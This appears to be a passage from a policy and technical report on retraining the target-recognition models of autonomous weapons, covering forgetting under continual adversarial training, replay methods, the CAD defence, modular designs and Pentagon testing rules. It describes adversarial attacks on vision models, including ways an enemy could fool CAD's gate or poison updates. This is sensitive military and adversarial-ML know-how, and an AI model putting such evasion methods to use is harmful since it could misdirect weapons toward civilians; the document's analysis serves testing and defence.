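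The benefit faded with further updates. After training on the fourth attack, union accuracy was 19.2 percent, far better than the 2.5 percent without the penalty but worse than the same model's 31.3 percent before any updates. Although each update trained the model against the newest attack, an enemy free to use all four would have succeeded more often after the updates.

Even with the penalty, a model is still weak against many attacks it hasn't trained on. Dai and colleagues took models trained only on the total-change attack and tested them against 12 types of attack, including artificial snow and patterns like wood grain. Union accuracy was 0.1 percent without the penalty and 5.9 percent with it. A version that needs less computation, because it uses random noise instead of searching for the worst alteration, did about as well in this test but often made results worse during later fine-tuning.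 *Learning to Verify* (2026) notes that the mismatch between the attacks in training and those in use remains a recognised weakness of adversarial training.

### Bringing back the old attacks

Replay addresses forgetting more directly by including old attacks in later training, so that the loss rises if the model stops resisting them. Dai and colleagues compared two kinds of replay. Sampled replay picks one known attack for each small batch of pictures, more often picking attacks that the model currently handles badly. Worst-attack replay tries every known attack on every picture and trains the model on the one that does the most damage.

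The next table gives the results after all four attacks. Accuracy is in percent. The total hours include the initial training.

| Method | Union accuracy | Average over the four attacks | Unaltered pictures | Hours for last update | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 2.5 | 42.3 | 90.4 | 3.1 | 16.1 |
| Newest attack only, with penalty | 19.2 | 46.0 | 90.5 | 4.2 | 27.9 |
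| Sampled replay | 29.4 | 54.4 | 86.6 | 2.3 | 15.7 |
| Sampled replay, with penalty | 34.9 | 58.9 | 87.6 | 3.4 | 26.9 |
| Worst-attack replay | 36.0 | 57.7 | 83.6 | 8.5 | 26.8 |
| Retraining from scratch on worst attacks | 37.4 | 54.2 | 84.3 | 61.1 | 61.1 |

Replay helped more than the penalty. Sampled replay alone reached 29.4 percent, ten points above the penalty alone, and took less time. Adding the penalty to sampled replay gained another 5.5 points, the improvement Dai and colleagues emphasise. But worst-attack replay without the penalty did slightly better than this combination, in about the same total time. So how a defender chooses which old attacks to replay may matter as much as the penalty.

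The choice between these two methods is close. The tables don't report variation across repeated runs, so a one-point difference could be chance, and with 25 epochs per update the two tied at about 36.8 percent. Sampled replay with the penalty was four points better on unaltered pictures. That could matter a lot in a weapon, because most of the objects it encounters will be buses, tractors and trees that nobody has disguised.

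The methods also differ in how long the newest update takes to train, and only that part of the training time lengthens the exposure window. Worst-attack replay took 4.0 hours for the second attack, 5.6 for the third and 8.5 for the fourth, because the program has to try every known attack on each picture. Sampled replay stayed at about 2.3 hours. Five or six extra hours hardly matter if testing and approval take a week, but the difference would be larger with a library of 50 attacks.

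Retraining from scratch gave the highest union accuracy in this experiment, by 1.4 points, and took 61 hours, or 55.5 according to another table in the paper. A version of retraining that picks a known attack at random for each batch took 13 hours and reached 30.8 percent. A force could field a fine-tuned model quickly and retrain from scratch in the background, although it would then have two new models to test.

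Even in the best result, an enemy who can choose among four known attacks succeeds on more than 60 percent of the pictures, so δₖ in the formal goal would have to be at least 0.63. It's hard to imagine a military accepting that, even though these attackers have advantages that a real enemy may lack.

### How well the ranking holds up

Dai and colleagues repeated the comparison with the attacks in a different order and on two other collections of pictures. ImageNette has larger photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-100 has tiny pictures like those in CIFAR-10 but in 100 classes. The table shows the final union accuracy in percent. "TC first" means training began with the total-change attack, and "PP first" means it began with the per-pixel attack.

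| Method | CIFAR-10, PP first | ImageNette, TC first | ImageNette, PP first | CIFAR-100, TC first | CIFAR-100, PP first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 15.8 | 22.6 | 50.3 | 1.4 | 9.9 |
| Newest attack only, with penalty | 24.2 | 35.6 | 43.0 | 3.8 | 8.0 |
| Sampled replay | 37.2 | 36.3 | 50.6 | 10.6 | 15.8 |
| Sampled replay, with penalty | 38.2 | 42.6 | 52.0 | 8.1 | 16.0 |
| Worst-attack replay | 41.5 | 41.4 | 54.2 | 14.6 | 18.6 |
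| Retraining from scratch on worst attacks | 37.4 | 55.3 | 55.3 | 18.7 | 19.2 |

Both kinds of replay beat training on the newest attack alone in every case, although sampled replay's lead on ImageNette was negligible when training began with the per-pixel attack. The penalty is less reliable. On CIFAR-100, adding it to sampled replay made results worse for one order of attacks and barely changed them for the other. Without replay, the penalty made results worse in two of the five cases.

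Retraining from scratch did better than fine-tuning on ImageNette and CIFAR-100, in one case by almost 13 points. It did worse on CIFAR-10 when training began with the per-pixel attack. Dai and colleagues say it remains unclear which is better in general.

The starting attack can matter more than the method. On ImageNette, worst-attack replay reached 41.4 percent after starting with the total-change attack and 54.2 percent after starting with the per-pixel attack, although both runs had trained on the same four attacks by the end. Developers choose the starting attack before fielding, when they have time to try several, but they can't know which will suit the attacks the enemy invents later.

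Replay also protects only against attacks the defender knows. In the main experiment, the first update with sampled replay and the penalty taught the model to resist warping and preserved most of its resistance to the total-change attack. But it cut accuracy against the per-pixel attack, which the model hadn't yet trained on, from 34.0 to 15.4 percent. An update can therefore remove protection the defender didn't know the model had, and testing against known attacks wouldn't reveal the loss.

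A larger model may be able to retain defences against more attacks, and Dai and colleagues suggest adding parameters as the list of attacks grows. A small drone's processor limits how many its maker can add.

### When the old data isn't available

Replay requires the defender to keep old attacks, either as stored pictures or as programs that can recreate them. Dai and colleagues regard forgetting as less of a problem here than in other kinds of machine learning, because a defender still knows how to produce old attacks. That may not hold for every organisation, since a contractor might take over a model without the classified data its predecessor used.

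Zhou and Hua's method for this situation, pseudo-replay, uses the old model as a teacher. They take pictures that carry the new attack and alter them by adding random noise, rotating them, cropping them or blending two together. They then train the new model to match the old model's outputs on these altered pictures while it also learns to resist the new attack. This preserves much of the old behaviour without using any of the old data.

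The researchers tested pseudo-replay with two attacks that compute changes to each pixel, a quick one-step attack and a stronger many-step attack. On CIFAR-10, they trained a model against the many-step attack and then against the one-step attack. Accuracy against the many-step attack ended at 17.1 percent with ordinary adversarial training and 43.0 percent with pseudo-replay, about as high as when they trained on both attacks together. Accuracy against the one-step attack was lower with pseudo-replay, at 52.3 percent instead of 60.2.

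Zhou and Hua found that forgetting was worse when an easy attack followed a hard one than when the order was reversed. In principle, an enemy could exploit this by using a crude attack first, in the hope that a hasty update would weaken the defence against a better one.

The two attacks in these experiments are similar because both change pixel values within the same limits. Noisy or blended versions of one may resemble the other enough to substitute for it. Wang, Wang and Qian (2025), in *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training*, argue that pseudo-replay may fail when the attacks differ widely. Pictures of tanks with tires probably contain little information about thermal camouflage, even after cropping and blending.

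Another approach, gradient projection, restricts how the parameters can change. *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning* (Ru, Cao and colleagues, 2024) starts with a single layer of a network. If X holds the layer's inputs for old pictures and ΔW is the change to its weights, then the layer's output for those pictures stays the same as long as XΔW = 0. A second condition of the same form keeps the output as sensitive to small changes in the picture as it was before. Attacks exploit that sensitivity, so keeping it low should preserve the defence.

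Meeting both conditions exactly would leave almost no room to learn. Ru and colleagues therefore find the directions that matter most for the old pictures and store only those. During later training, they remove the part of each weight change that lies along a stored direction. They don't need to keep the old pictures.

Projection preserves the answers chosen for protection, but it can make other answers wrong. In the toy model, the score of a thermally camouflaged tank stays at 0.84 if every increase in the weight on heat comes with a decrease one-fifth as large in the weight on shape. If the weights no longer have to add up to 1, training can raise the weight on heat from 0.2 to 0.7 and lower the weight on shape from 0.8 to 0.7. A tank with tires then also scores 0.84. But the score of a truck with a hot engine and nothing of a tank's shape rises from 0.2 to 0.7, and the model classifies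 it as a tank.

Ru and colleagues also report that the more directions they store, the less the model can learn, and that the method works only against somewhat smaller changes to the picture than other studies usually allow. Their experiments added new sets of images to classify instead of new attacks. Bai and colleagues, who added new classes of object, also found that models lost resistance to attacks. Even an update with no security purpose, such as one that teaches a weapon's model to recognise a new type of vehicle, could therefore weaken the weapon's defences.

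Other recent methods avoid sharing all the parameters. Wang and colleagues combine small add-on modules differently for each attack, and *SHIELD* (2025) has a second network generate separate weights for each task. In a test with seven attacks in sequence on a large photo collection, Wang and colleagues' model got 61 to 64 percent right under each attack, compared with 55 to 58 percent for a method that replays stored examples. These figures cover each attack separately, so they don't measure the model's accuracy if the enemy could pick the most effective attack for each picture.

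Repeatedly updating a model creates risks besides forgetting. An enemy who has captured an old version could compute attacks on it and try them on the new one. *Exploring Cross-Stage Adversarial Transferability in Class-Incremental Continual Learning* (2025) examines this danger. *Catastrophic Learning* (2026) describes how an attacker could tamper with the training data for one update so that the model learns badly in later ones.

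### Does the same thing happen to a weapon's detector?

Most of these experiments use classifiers, which label a picture that usually shows one main object. A weapon needs an object detector, which must locate objects in a large scene. The attacks in the experiments are also digital and can change every pixel, while an enemy in the field can change only physical things, such as the surface of a tank.

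The cause of forgetting should still apply to detectors, because they also have shared parameters and developers also train them by lowering a loss on whatever examples they supply. Researchers have found forgetting in several types of network and on pictures ranging from handwritten digits to photographs. How much a detector would forget is much less certain. Even with the same four attacks on ImageNette, training on the newest attack alone ended at 22.6 percent when the attacks came in one order and 50.3 percent in another.

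The experiments probably make the models look weaker than they would be in the field. Dai and colleagues let the attacker use the model's parameters to compute a fresh alteration for every picture and every new version of the model. An enemy who hasn't captured a weapon would find that difficult, and a pattern painted on a tank can't change with each picture the weapon takes.

In other respects the defender's task is easier in the experiments. Continual adaptive robustness assumes that the defender learns how to generate each attack and can apply it to thousands of labelled pictures. The 2024 paper by Dai and colleagues also describes a harder problem, in which the defender has only the altered pictures that arrive during use. These have no labels and no unaltered versions for comparison, there may be only a few of them, and the enemy may have planted some to poison the training.

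Tires are easier to deal with than computed patterns, because an army that has worked out what the enemy is doing can put tires on its own tanks and photograph them. Those photographs remain useful for replay after each update. Stored pictures of computed patterns would show only what worked on older models, so the defender would have to keep the program that generates the patterns and run it again on every new version of the model.

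Research on detectors has concentrated on clothing with computed textures and on patches, which are printed patterns attached to objects. *PBCAT* (2025) warns of overfitting, where a detector trained on patches may learn to resist little else. Its method trains detectors on pictures that combine patches with small changes elsewhere in the image, and these detectors also resisted clothing textures they hadn't trained on. That is encouraging for unforeseen attacks, but it doesn't show whether a later update would erase the protection.

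*Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) reports the experiment closest to a series of updates. The experiment trains a detector called YOLOv10b on a patch computed to fool it, computes a new patch against the hardened detector, and repeats. This resembles the contest between a weapon's developers and an enemy who answers each fix, except that every attack in the experiment is a patch. If the experiments on classifiers are any guide, retraining a detector against an enemy who moves from patches to netting to tires would weaken its old defences more.

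*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that researchers have tried physical attacks in only a limited range of real scenes. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports that one outfit defeated several defences in the physical world. It is hard to find experiments that train a detector against one kind of physical attack after another and then retest it against the earlier ones. Until somebody runs them on military sensors, a force that updates a detector can't assume from classifier results that replay has preserved enough of the old protection.

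## Can one part be updated while the rest stays as tested?

Retraining puts every earlier test result in doubt because it can change any of a model's parameters. Engineers can instead try to confine the change by freezing most of the weapon's software and replacing or adding one small part. If the frozen parts still behave as they did in testing, only the new part needs new evidence.

The rest often does not stay as tested. An unchanged part gives the same output for the same input, but an update elsewhere can change its input. Suppose a rule lets the weapon attack when the perception model's confidence score for "tank" is above 0.9, and that in testing 2 buses in 1,000 scored that high. A new model recognises more disguised tanks but gives higher scores to everything, so 9 buses in 1,000 now score above 0.9. The weapon would attack buses more than four times as often, even though the rule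 is the same.

Parts also affect each other through the hardware they share. If the perception model takes 50 milliseconds per picture, the weapon can process 20 pictures a second. A new module that adds 30 milliseconds on the same processor cuts this to 12.5. A vehicle moving at 20 metres a second then travels 1.6 metres between pictures instead of 1 metre, and the unchanged tracking software may lose it.

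The next table lists five ways to confine a change.

| Design | What an update changes | What it leaves alone | Cost on a small drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter on a fixed model | A few added parameters | The base model's parameters | Little memory, power or delay |
| One expert per attack | The set of models, and often how the weapon combines them | The older models | Memory for every expert; power and delay for each one that runs |
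| Threat library | Entries in the library | The matching software and the old entries | Very little |
| Cross-checked sensors | The model for one sensor | The other sensors and their models | Weight and power for another sensor; time to line up the data |
| Fixed limits | Whichever learned part engineers replace | The code that enforces the limits | Almost none |

### Adapters and experts

An adapter is a small set of new parameters that engineers add to a trained model. In a common version, a layer that used to multiply its input x by a matrix W computes Wx + BAx instead. W stays frozen, and training changes only the matrices A and B. If W is 1,000 by 1,000, it holds a million numbers. If A has eight rows and B has eight columns, the adapter holds 16,000, or 1.6 percent as many. A force could send an update that small over a poor radio link.

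Even with W frozen, the adapter can also change the model's answers for buses and undisguised tanks, because every picture passes through W + BA while the adapter is on. The main benefit for testing is that engineers can restore the old model exactly by switching the adapter off. They could also switch it on only for pictures that seem to carry the new attack, but the weapon would then depend on the detector that picks out those pictures.

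Another option is to train a separate model, or expert, for each attack. Adding an expert leaves the old ones unchanged but can change their combined output. Suppose the weapon treats an object as a tank if any expert does, and each expert wrongly flags 1 percent of trucks. If their errors are independent, five experts together flag 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9 percent, and ten flag 9.6 percent. Requiring all the experts to agree would prevent this increase, but the weapon would then miss any disguised tank that only the new expert detected.

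Averaging has a milder form of the same problem, since nine experts that miss the tank can outweigh the one that recognises it. Designers therefore often add a gate, a small model that sets each expert's weight for each picture.

### How Continual Adversarial Defense works

*Continual Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2023) combines several of these ideas in a system called CAD. CAD leaves the original classifier unchanged and adds a second network, the defence model, for attacked pictures. The defence model has a feature extractor, which turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a final layer, which turns the list into class scores. The researchers train both on one initial attack and then freeze the feature extractor, so later updates change only the final layer.

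Each new attack gets its own set of outputs. With ten classes numbered from 0 to 9, a dog altered by the first attack might belong to output 5, one altered by the second to output 15, and one altered by the third to output 25. The program finds the highest-scoring output, divides its number by ten and keeps the remainder, so all three outputs mean "dog". CAD thus gives each cluster that Zhou and Hua described its own output, instead of forcing the network to merge them.

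An update makes only four passes through ten labelled pictures per class. A network can easily memorise so few examples without learning anything general. CAD prepares for this during initial training by reserving outputs for future attacks, which packs the known classes more tightly and leaves room between them. It also trains on blends of pictures from different classes as stand-ins for attacks that don't exist yet. Before each update, it discards new examples it already classifies correctly.

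CAD saves memory by storing prototypes instead of the old pictures. Each prototype is the average of the feature extractor's lists for one class under one attack, and CAD replays the prototypes in later updates. Nine attacks on 100 classes produce 900 prototypes. ResNet-50, the network that Wang and colleagues used for their larger photographs, turns each picture into a list of 2,048 numbers, so the prototypes take about 7 megabytes. The 8,000 pictures from eight updates would take about 1.2 gigabytes uncompressed. The feature extractor has to stay frozen, because if it changed, the stored averages would no longer match the lists it produces.

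The gate is a network with four layers that outputs two weights, w₁ and w₂, for each picture:

final scores = w₁ × original model's scores + w₂ × defence model's scores

The researchers train the gate once, at the start. They use generic alterations so that it learns to tell altered pictures from unaltered ones, whatever the attack.

### What CAD achieved

One experiment used ImageNet-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. The experiment started with a standard per-pixel attack and added eight related ones. The next table shows the percentage of photographs each method classified correctly.

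| Method | Range over the nine attacks | Unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no defence | 0–0.2 | 89.8 |
| Best adversarial training method | 69.3–71.8 | 78.8 |
| Best method that cleans pictures first | 74.8–78.3 | 74.0 |
| CAD | 81.9–83.7 | 88.1 |

CAD lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by less than two points, much less than rival defences did. But the comparison probably makes CAD look better than it is, because the attackers computed their alterations to fool the original model and didn't know about CAD.

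More varied attacks were harder to defend against. On CIFAR-10, the researchers mixed attacks that change many pixels slightly with attacks that change only one pixel or a few. CAD's average accuracy over the attacks so far fell from 94.5 percent at the start to 78.2 percent after eight updates, compared with 75.3 percent for the best rival method. A version with plenty of examples and a separate defence model for each attack ended at 95.2 percent, so the attacks were learnable, and CAD lost 17 points by using fewer examples and less memory. A small drone might have to work within similar limits. Ten copies of the network in that experiment, which has about 36 million parameters, would take up roughly 1.5 gigabytes.

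Some of CAD's losses probably come from competition between outputs. An old output may give an old picture the same score as before, but a new output can now score higher and produce the wrong answer. Prototypes reduce this problem. In a shorter test with four attacks, CAD averaged 85.3 percent with prototypes and 78.5 percent without them.

Wang and colleagues designed CAD to run in the cloud. On a drone, every picture would have to pass through two large networks and the gate, which would roughly double the memory and computing needed. That matters for a vehicle, and Lopez Pellicer and colleagues include speed and resource use among the four criteria they use to score 30 defences. The updates would be small. With 100 classes, each attack adds about 205,000 parameters, less than 1 percent of the size of ResNet-50.

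### Would the updates ever stop?

Wang and colleagues also claim that CAD's performance levels off after enough updates, at which point it may resist new attacks without further training. Its average accuracy on four attacks it hadn't trained on rose from 71.9 percent to 77 percent after four updates. When they continued the sequence with simulated attacks, accuracy reached 80 percent after 10 updates, 86 percent after 20 and just under 89 percent after both 30 and 40. They acknowledge that too few real attacks exist to find the true plateau.

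The evidence for saturation is narrow. All four test attacks make small changes across the picture within the same per-pixel limit as the training attacks, and several are variants of one another. When the attacks were more varied, average accuracy fell as more were added. Even at the plateau, 11 percent of pictures are misread, and an enemy can look for what those pictures have in common.

More seriously, none of these attackers adapted to CAD. An enemy who had captured a weapon could compute an attack against the gate and both models together. The original model gets almost every attacked picture wrong, so the enemy needs an alteration that fools the original model and also makes the gate treat the picture as unaltered. The defence model's training then hardly matters. Updates never change the gate, so the same trick could keep working after each one.

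The enemy could also make a small change that causes the gate to send ordinary pictures to the defence model. This could cause many mistakes, and for a weapon some of those pictures would show civilian vehicles. Without the gate, CAD's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures fell from 95.8 to 55.9 percent.

There seems to be no published test of CAD against such an enemy, but similar defences have a poor record. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) defeated several combined defences, including a group of specialist classifiers, by attacking each combination as a whole. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) got past 13 published defences with attacks tailored to each. CAD may well reduce the number of updates needed against attackers who reuse known methods, but it gives little reason to expect that an enemy who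 studies the weapon will run out of new methods.

### Libraries, sensors and fixed limits

A threat library has the same competition problem as CAD's final layer. If the software matches each signal to the closest entry, a new entry for an enemy radar can capture signals that used to match a civilian one. But in a library, engineers can check the new entry for overlaps with all the old ones before anyone flies with it.

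Checking one sensor against another trades missed targets for false ones. Suppose that the camera's model recognises 30 percent of tanks with tires and mistakes 1 percent of buses for tanks, while the radar's model recognises 90 percent of the tanks and mistakes 10 percent of the buses. If their errors are independent, the two combinations give these results:

| Rule | Tanks with tires recognised | Buses mistaken for tanks |
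|---|---|---|
| Both sensors must agree | 27% | 0.1% |
| Either sensor is enough | 93% | 10.9% |

Requiring the camera and radar to agree protects the buses, but then a disguise that fools only the camera can stop the weapon from attacking. Both sensors may also be fooled at once, since a good decoy can imitate a tank's shape and its radar echo. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues warn that combining sensors can amplify an attack. For example, if the software uses whichever reading has the higher confidence score, an alteration that gives the camera's model high confidence in a wrong answer can override a correct radar reading.

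Fixed limits are ordinary code that restricts what any learned part can trigger. They can preserve test evidence better than the other designs, but only if their inputs don't come from the part that changed. A rule against firing outside a certain area uses the weapon's position, so it works the same way with any perception model. It still fails if the position is wrong or if other software can bypass the rule and reach the trigger. A rule against firing at buses uses the perception model's output. If a new model labels a bus "tank", the rule permits the attack, so testers must recheck the rule with every new model.

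### Do standard interfaces preserve test evidence?

The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* requires weapons programmes to use a modular open system approach as far as practicable. Under this approach, engineers build a weapon from parts they can add, remove or replace separately, and connect them through defined interfaces. An interface might specify the shape of a plug, its voltage and the format of the data that passes through it.

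GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, found that 14 of 20 programmes said they used a modular approach to at least some extent. None had formally analysed its costs and benefits. The Navy's AARGM-ER missile programme decided against the approach because of near-term cost and delay. It also didn't obtain the data rights it would have needed, so upgrades may take longer. Air Force leaders insisted on the approach for the Stand-in Attack Weapon, a missile that shares a parent design with the AARGM-ER, although officials expected it to make development slower and more expensive. Officials on the Navy programme agreed that the approach's main value for a single-use weapon is rapid upgrades as threats change.

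Openness also carries a security risk. Programme officials told GAO that public interfaces may help adversaries find and exploit weaknesses. Still, since December 2024 the law has required the Pentagon to publish its standards for the approach, unless the Secretary of Defense approves an exception.

The Air Force has written a standard for autonomous aircraft, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA). Defense One's *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy* (2026) reported in February that the service used it to put software from RTX Collins on General Atomics' YFQ-42 and software from Shield AI on Anduril's YFQ-44, both prototypes of drones that will fly alongside crewed fighters. The Air Force concluded that it could separate mission software from specific aircraft. But these two pairings put each company's software on only one aircraft, so they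 show that the standard works with different products but provide less evidence about what happens when those products are swapped.

Smith (2026), in *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy*, reports that A-GRA and a related standard separate mission software from safety-critical flight systems, so that the Air Force can update the mission software without affecting airworthiness. This may be the best case for keeping earlier test evidence, because an aircraft's ability to fly safely needn't depend on how it recognises tanks. But airworthiness covers only safe flight, so an airworthy drone can still attack the wrong target, such as a bus.

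The legal definition of the approach requires somebody to verify the interfaces. Each interface must comply with an accepted standard where a suitable one exists, or come with a description of how parts exchange values and what each value means. In the earlier example, an interface might require a confidence score between 0 and 1. The old and new models both comply, although one gives 2 buses in 1,000 a score above 0.9 and the other gives 9. The new model would run without changes to the other parts, but the old test result would be wrong for it.

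A stricter interface could require that at least 99 percent of objects scoring above 0.9 are tanks. But a part could meet that requirement in testing and fail it in the field, because the percentage depends on how many tanks and buses the weapon encounters and on how the enemy disguises them. Testers are also unlikely to try every combination of parts, since a weapon with five replaceable parts and three approved versions of each has 3⁵, or 243, possible configurations.

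*Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction from the Department of War (DoW), as the Pentagon now calls itself, has been in force since September. It requires modular software whose components developers can deploy independently. It also directs officials to accept existing standard evidence instead of repeating assessments. Its examples are lists of software components, build records, security scans and data on how the software is running. These help officials decide whether software is secure enough to operate, but they don't measure how often a model mistakes a bus for a tank. For AI, the instruction separately requires developers to meet performance benchmarks before deployment and to keep monitoring them afterwards.

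*Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, envisages modules that developers can validate independently. But it lists incremental certification, which would approve a change without recertifying the whole system, as something to demonstrate between 2027 and 2029.

### The tires in two designs

Suppose that the fielded model recognised 900 of 1,000 tanks with thermal camouflage in testing, but testers later find that it recognises only 200 of 1,000 tanks with tires. It also mistakes 20 of 10,000 civilian vehicles for tanks. Engineers can retrain the whole model, or leave it unchanged and add a module that examines only the objects it rejects. With the module added, the weapon treats an object as a tank if either the model or the module identifies it as one.

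The next table shows what the engineers know about each design before they run new tests on the same objects. The numbers are invented.

| | Fielded model | Retrained whole | Fielded model plus module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal camouflage, recognised out of 1,000 | 900 | Unknown | At least 900 |
| Tires, recognised out of 1,000 | 200 | Unknown, probably higher | At least 200 |
| Civilian vehicles mistaken for tanks, out of 10,000 | 20 | Unknown | At least 20 |

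Retraining needs no extra memory or time on the weapon and might reduce the mistakes about civilian vehicles, but it guarantees nothing, even with replay. With the module, every vehicle the old model identifies as a tank still counts as one, so the weapon can't forget tanks it used to recognise, but it also keeps all the old mistakes and may add new ones. If the module finds 700 of the 800 tanks with tires that the model missed, and also flags 30 more civilian vehicles, the weapon recognises 900 of those tanks but makes 50 mistakes instead of 20. The old tests still guarantee a minimum level of protection against known disguises, but they no longer set a maximum on how often the weapon mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks.

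The guarantee also depends on how engineers connect the two parts. To save power, they might use a gate that sends objects with tires to the module and everything else to the old model. An enemy could then hang tires on a tank with thermal camouflage. The old model might have recognised the tank, but the gate would send it to a module that was never trained on thermal camouflage.

Engineers could restore some of the lost evidence about civilians by adding a fixed limit. Either part could still identify a tank, but the weapon would need an operator's consent to attack any target that only the module had identified. It could attack on its own only what the old model identifies, so the figure of 20 mistakes in 10,000 would still apply to those attacks, provided the module doesn't slow the model down or change its input. But if jamming cut the link to the operator, the weapon would again fail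 to attack 800 of every 1,000 tanks with tires.

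## What must be tested again after an update?

Whether engineers add a module or retrain the whole model, testers have to recheck some earlier results, but they can't test every situation. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), weather, terrain, clutter, enemy actions and friendly forces can combine into billions or trillions of situations. The original tests covered only a tiny sample of these, so after an update testers have to decide which situations to sample again and how often.

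### The Pentagon's rules for testing changes

Section 3 of the Department of Defense's 2023 directive applies to every US autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, however the military buys it. Developers must be able to reprogram the software rapidly. If a weapon needs senior review, tests must also show that they can do so fast enough to correct unintended behaviour in time. The directive doesn't set a deadline in days. Testers could meet the rule, for example, by giving the developers pictures of an unfamiliar disguise and timing how long they take to produce a working model.

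To check that a later change hasn't degraded critical safety features, testers must use the best methods the Pentagon has, including simulation and other automated tools where feasible. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's chief official for testing weapons under realistic conditions, decides how much of this extra testing a change needs.

The directive doesn't define "critical safety features". A rule that keeps the weapon inside a permitted area surely counts, and the ability to tell a bus from a tank should too. Resistance to thermal camouflage may not count, because a weapon that fails to detect a camouflaged tank doesn't endanger civilians by doing so. An update could therefore bring back an old weakness and still pass this check.

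A later manual, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), closes much of that gap. It requires testers to help evaluate any change in effectiveness that a model update causes. Tests of how well a system survives attack must include evasion (fooling the model) and data poisoning. The manual concentrates on models that learn from labelled examples. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, until test methods for them mature.

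### Operating states and neural networks

The directive has further rules for changes to a weapon's operating states. It defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system", and a state transition matrix as a table of how the system can move from one state to another. A simple weapon might have four states:

| From | To search | To track | To attack | To break off |
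|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | – | Yes | No | Yes |
| Track | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Attack | No | No | – | Yes |
| Break off | Yes | No | No | – |

An update might make the weapon search from a lower altitude so that it can see under netting. This changes the search state but none of the transitions, and the director can order extra tests of the weapon's search behavior. Another update might let the weapon attack straight from the search state, skipping the tracking stage, to catch fast-moving targets. That changes a "No" in the table to a "Yes", and under the directive such a change may require new operational tests of the whole system. Those tests may be needed because other parts of the design may have relied on the tracking stage. For example, a supervising operator may have needed the seconds spent tracking to stop a mistaken attack.

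This scheme works poorly for a retrained perception model. Retraining leaves the four states and the table unchanged, but the model's output determines when the weapon moves from tracking to attacking. In the earlier example, the retrained model gave high scores to 9 buses in 1,000 instead of 2, so the weapon would move from tracking a bus to attacking it far more often.

Testers could put probabilities in the table instead of "Yes" and "No", but then almost every retraining would change the table and could require tests of the whole system. They could also count the values inside the neural network as part of the weapon's status, since the definition is broad enough to include them. But those values differ for almost every picture, so almost every picture would put the weapon in a new state. Neither approach separates a harmless retraining from a dangerous one. The general duty to test changes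 still applies to retrained models, but the rules on states give the director little help in deciding how much to test them.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) offers a useful starting point. It proposes that developers write down each claim about a system together with the evidence for it, in a structured argument called an assurance case. After an update, engineers can look for claims that the evidence no longer supports. For example, if the update replaced the model that identifies targets, they need new evidence that the weapon rarely mistakes buses for tanks. The evidence that the weapon stays inside its permitted area may still hold if it comes from tests of navigation code that the update didn't change.

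An assurance case may also reveal gaps between the checks that specialist teams make. Kapusta and colleagues describe penetration testers who look for ordinary software flaws but never try altered images, and a safety board that checks whether a robot's mechanical parts are reliable. Both teams could pass a robot that an altered image would send in a dangerous direction. Kapusta and colleagues call for a new assessment after "major system changes", but leave developers to decide what counts as major. The Department of Defense guidebook also recommends assurance cases, though it warns that they take a lot of work and that overall confidence in one is hard to calculate.

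Some updates that aren't usually considered AI updates still affect the perception model. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, notes that new sensor software can change the data a model receives. An update that sharpens the camera's picture might therefore require new tests of a model whose parameters haven't changed.

### Repeating known attacks

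A regression test repeats an earlier test after a change to check that what worked before still works. A weapon's regression suite, its collection of such tests, would include every known attack as well as ordinary scenes with buses and tractors. The Department of Defense manual requires test plans to specify when and how often developers train each model, and what regression testing must follow.

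Testing an updated model on stored adversarial examples can give a misleading result, because the attacker computed them against the old model. Suppose the new model classifies 900 of 1,000 stored attack pictures correctly, but only 550 of 1,000 when testers run the same attack program against the new model to make new pictures. The first score indicates how well the update stops an enemy who reuses old patterns, while the second is a better guide to how it would perform against an enemy who captures an updated weapon and computes new ones.

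Testers have to make the regenerated attack at least as strong as the original. If they allow smaller changes to the picture, or run the search for less time, the update will look better than it is. Some defences also make the attack program fail without making the model much harder to fool. Testers can check for this by trying patterns computed on other models, and by designing attacks for the specific defence, as Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues did with the 13 defences they broke.

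How much work the suite takes depends on the attack:

| Attack | What testers can keep | What they must do for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Tires, netting, thermal camouflage | Photographs and recordings | Run the model on them; film again if the sensor or disguise has changed |
| Computed changes to a digital image | The attack program and old patterns | Compute new patterns against the new model |
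| Printed patches | Designs and photographs | Compute, print and film new patches |
| Jamming and spoofing | Recorded signals | Replay them; test live if the receiver has changed |
| Intrusion | Programs that exploited old flaws | Run them again and search the changed code for new flaws |

The suite should run on the version that goes onto the weapon. Developers may compress a model to fit on a drone's processor, and under the manual, testers should consider how compression affects it. A large model that passes every test on a server may lose some of its resistance to attacks when compressed.

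If developers know exactly what is in the suite, they may train the model to pass it. The manual therefore requires an independent set of test data that testers don't share with developers. Testers could also withhold some attacks, which might expose the kind of loss Dai and colleagues found when they tested their model against an attack it hadn't trained on.

Withheld data becomes less useful with repeated use. If developers submit 20 candidate models, all with a true accuracy of 70 percent, and testers score each on 1,000 pictures, the highest score will be about 73 percent by chance, assuming the models' errors are independent. The developers will choose that model even though it is no better than the others. According to the manual, the independent set is expected to grow over time, which helps with this problem and lets testers add new disguises.

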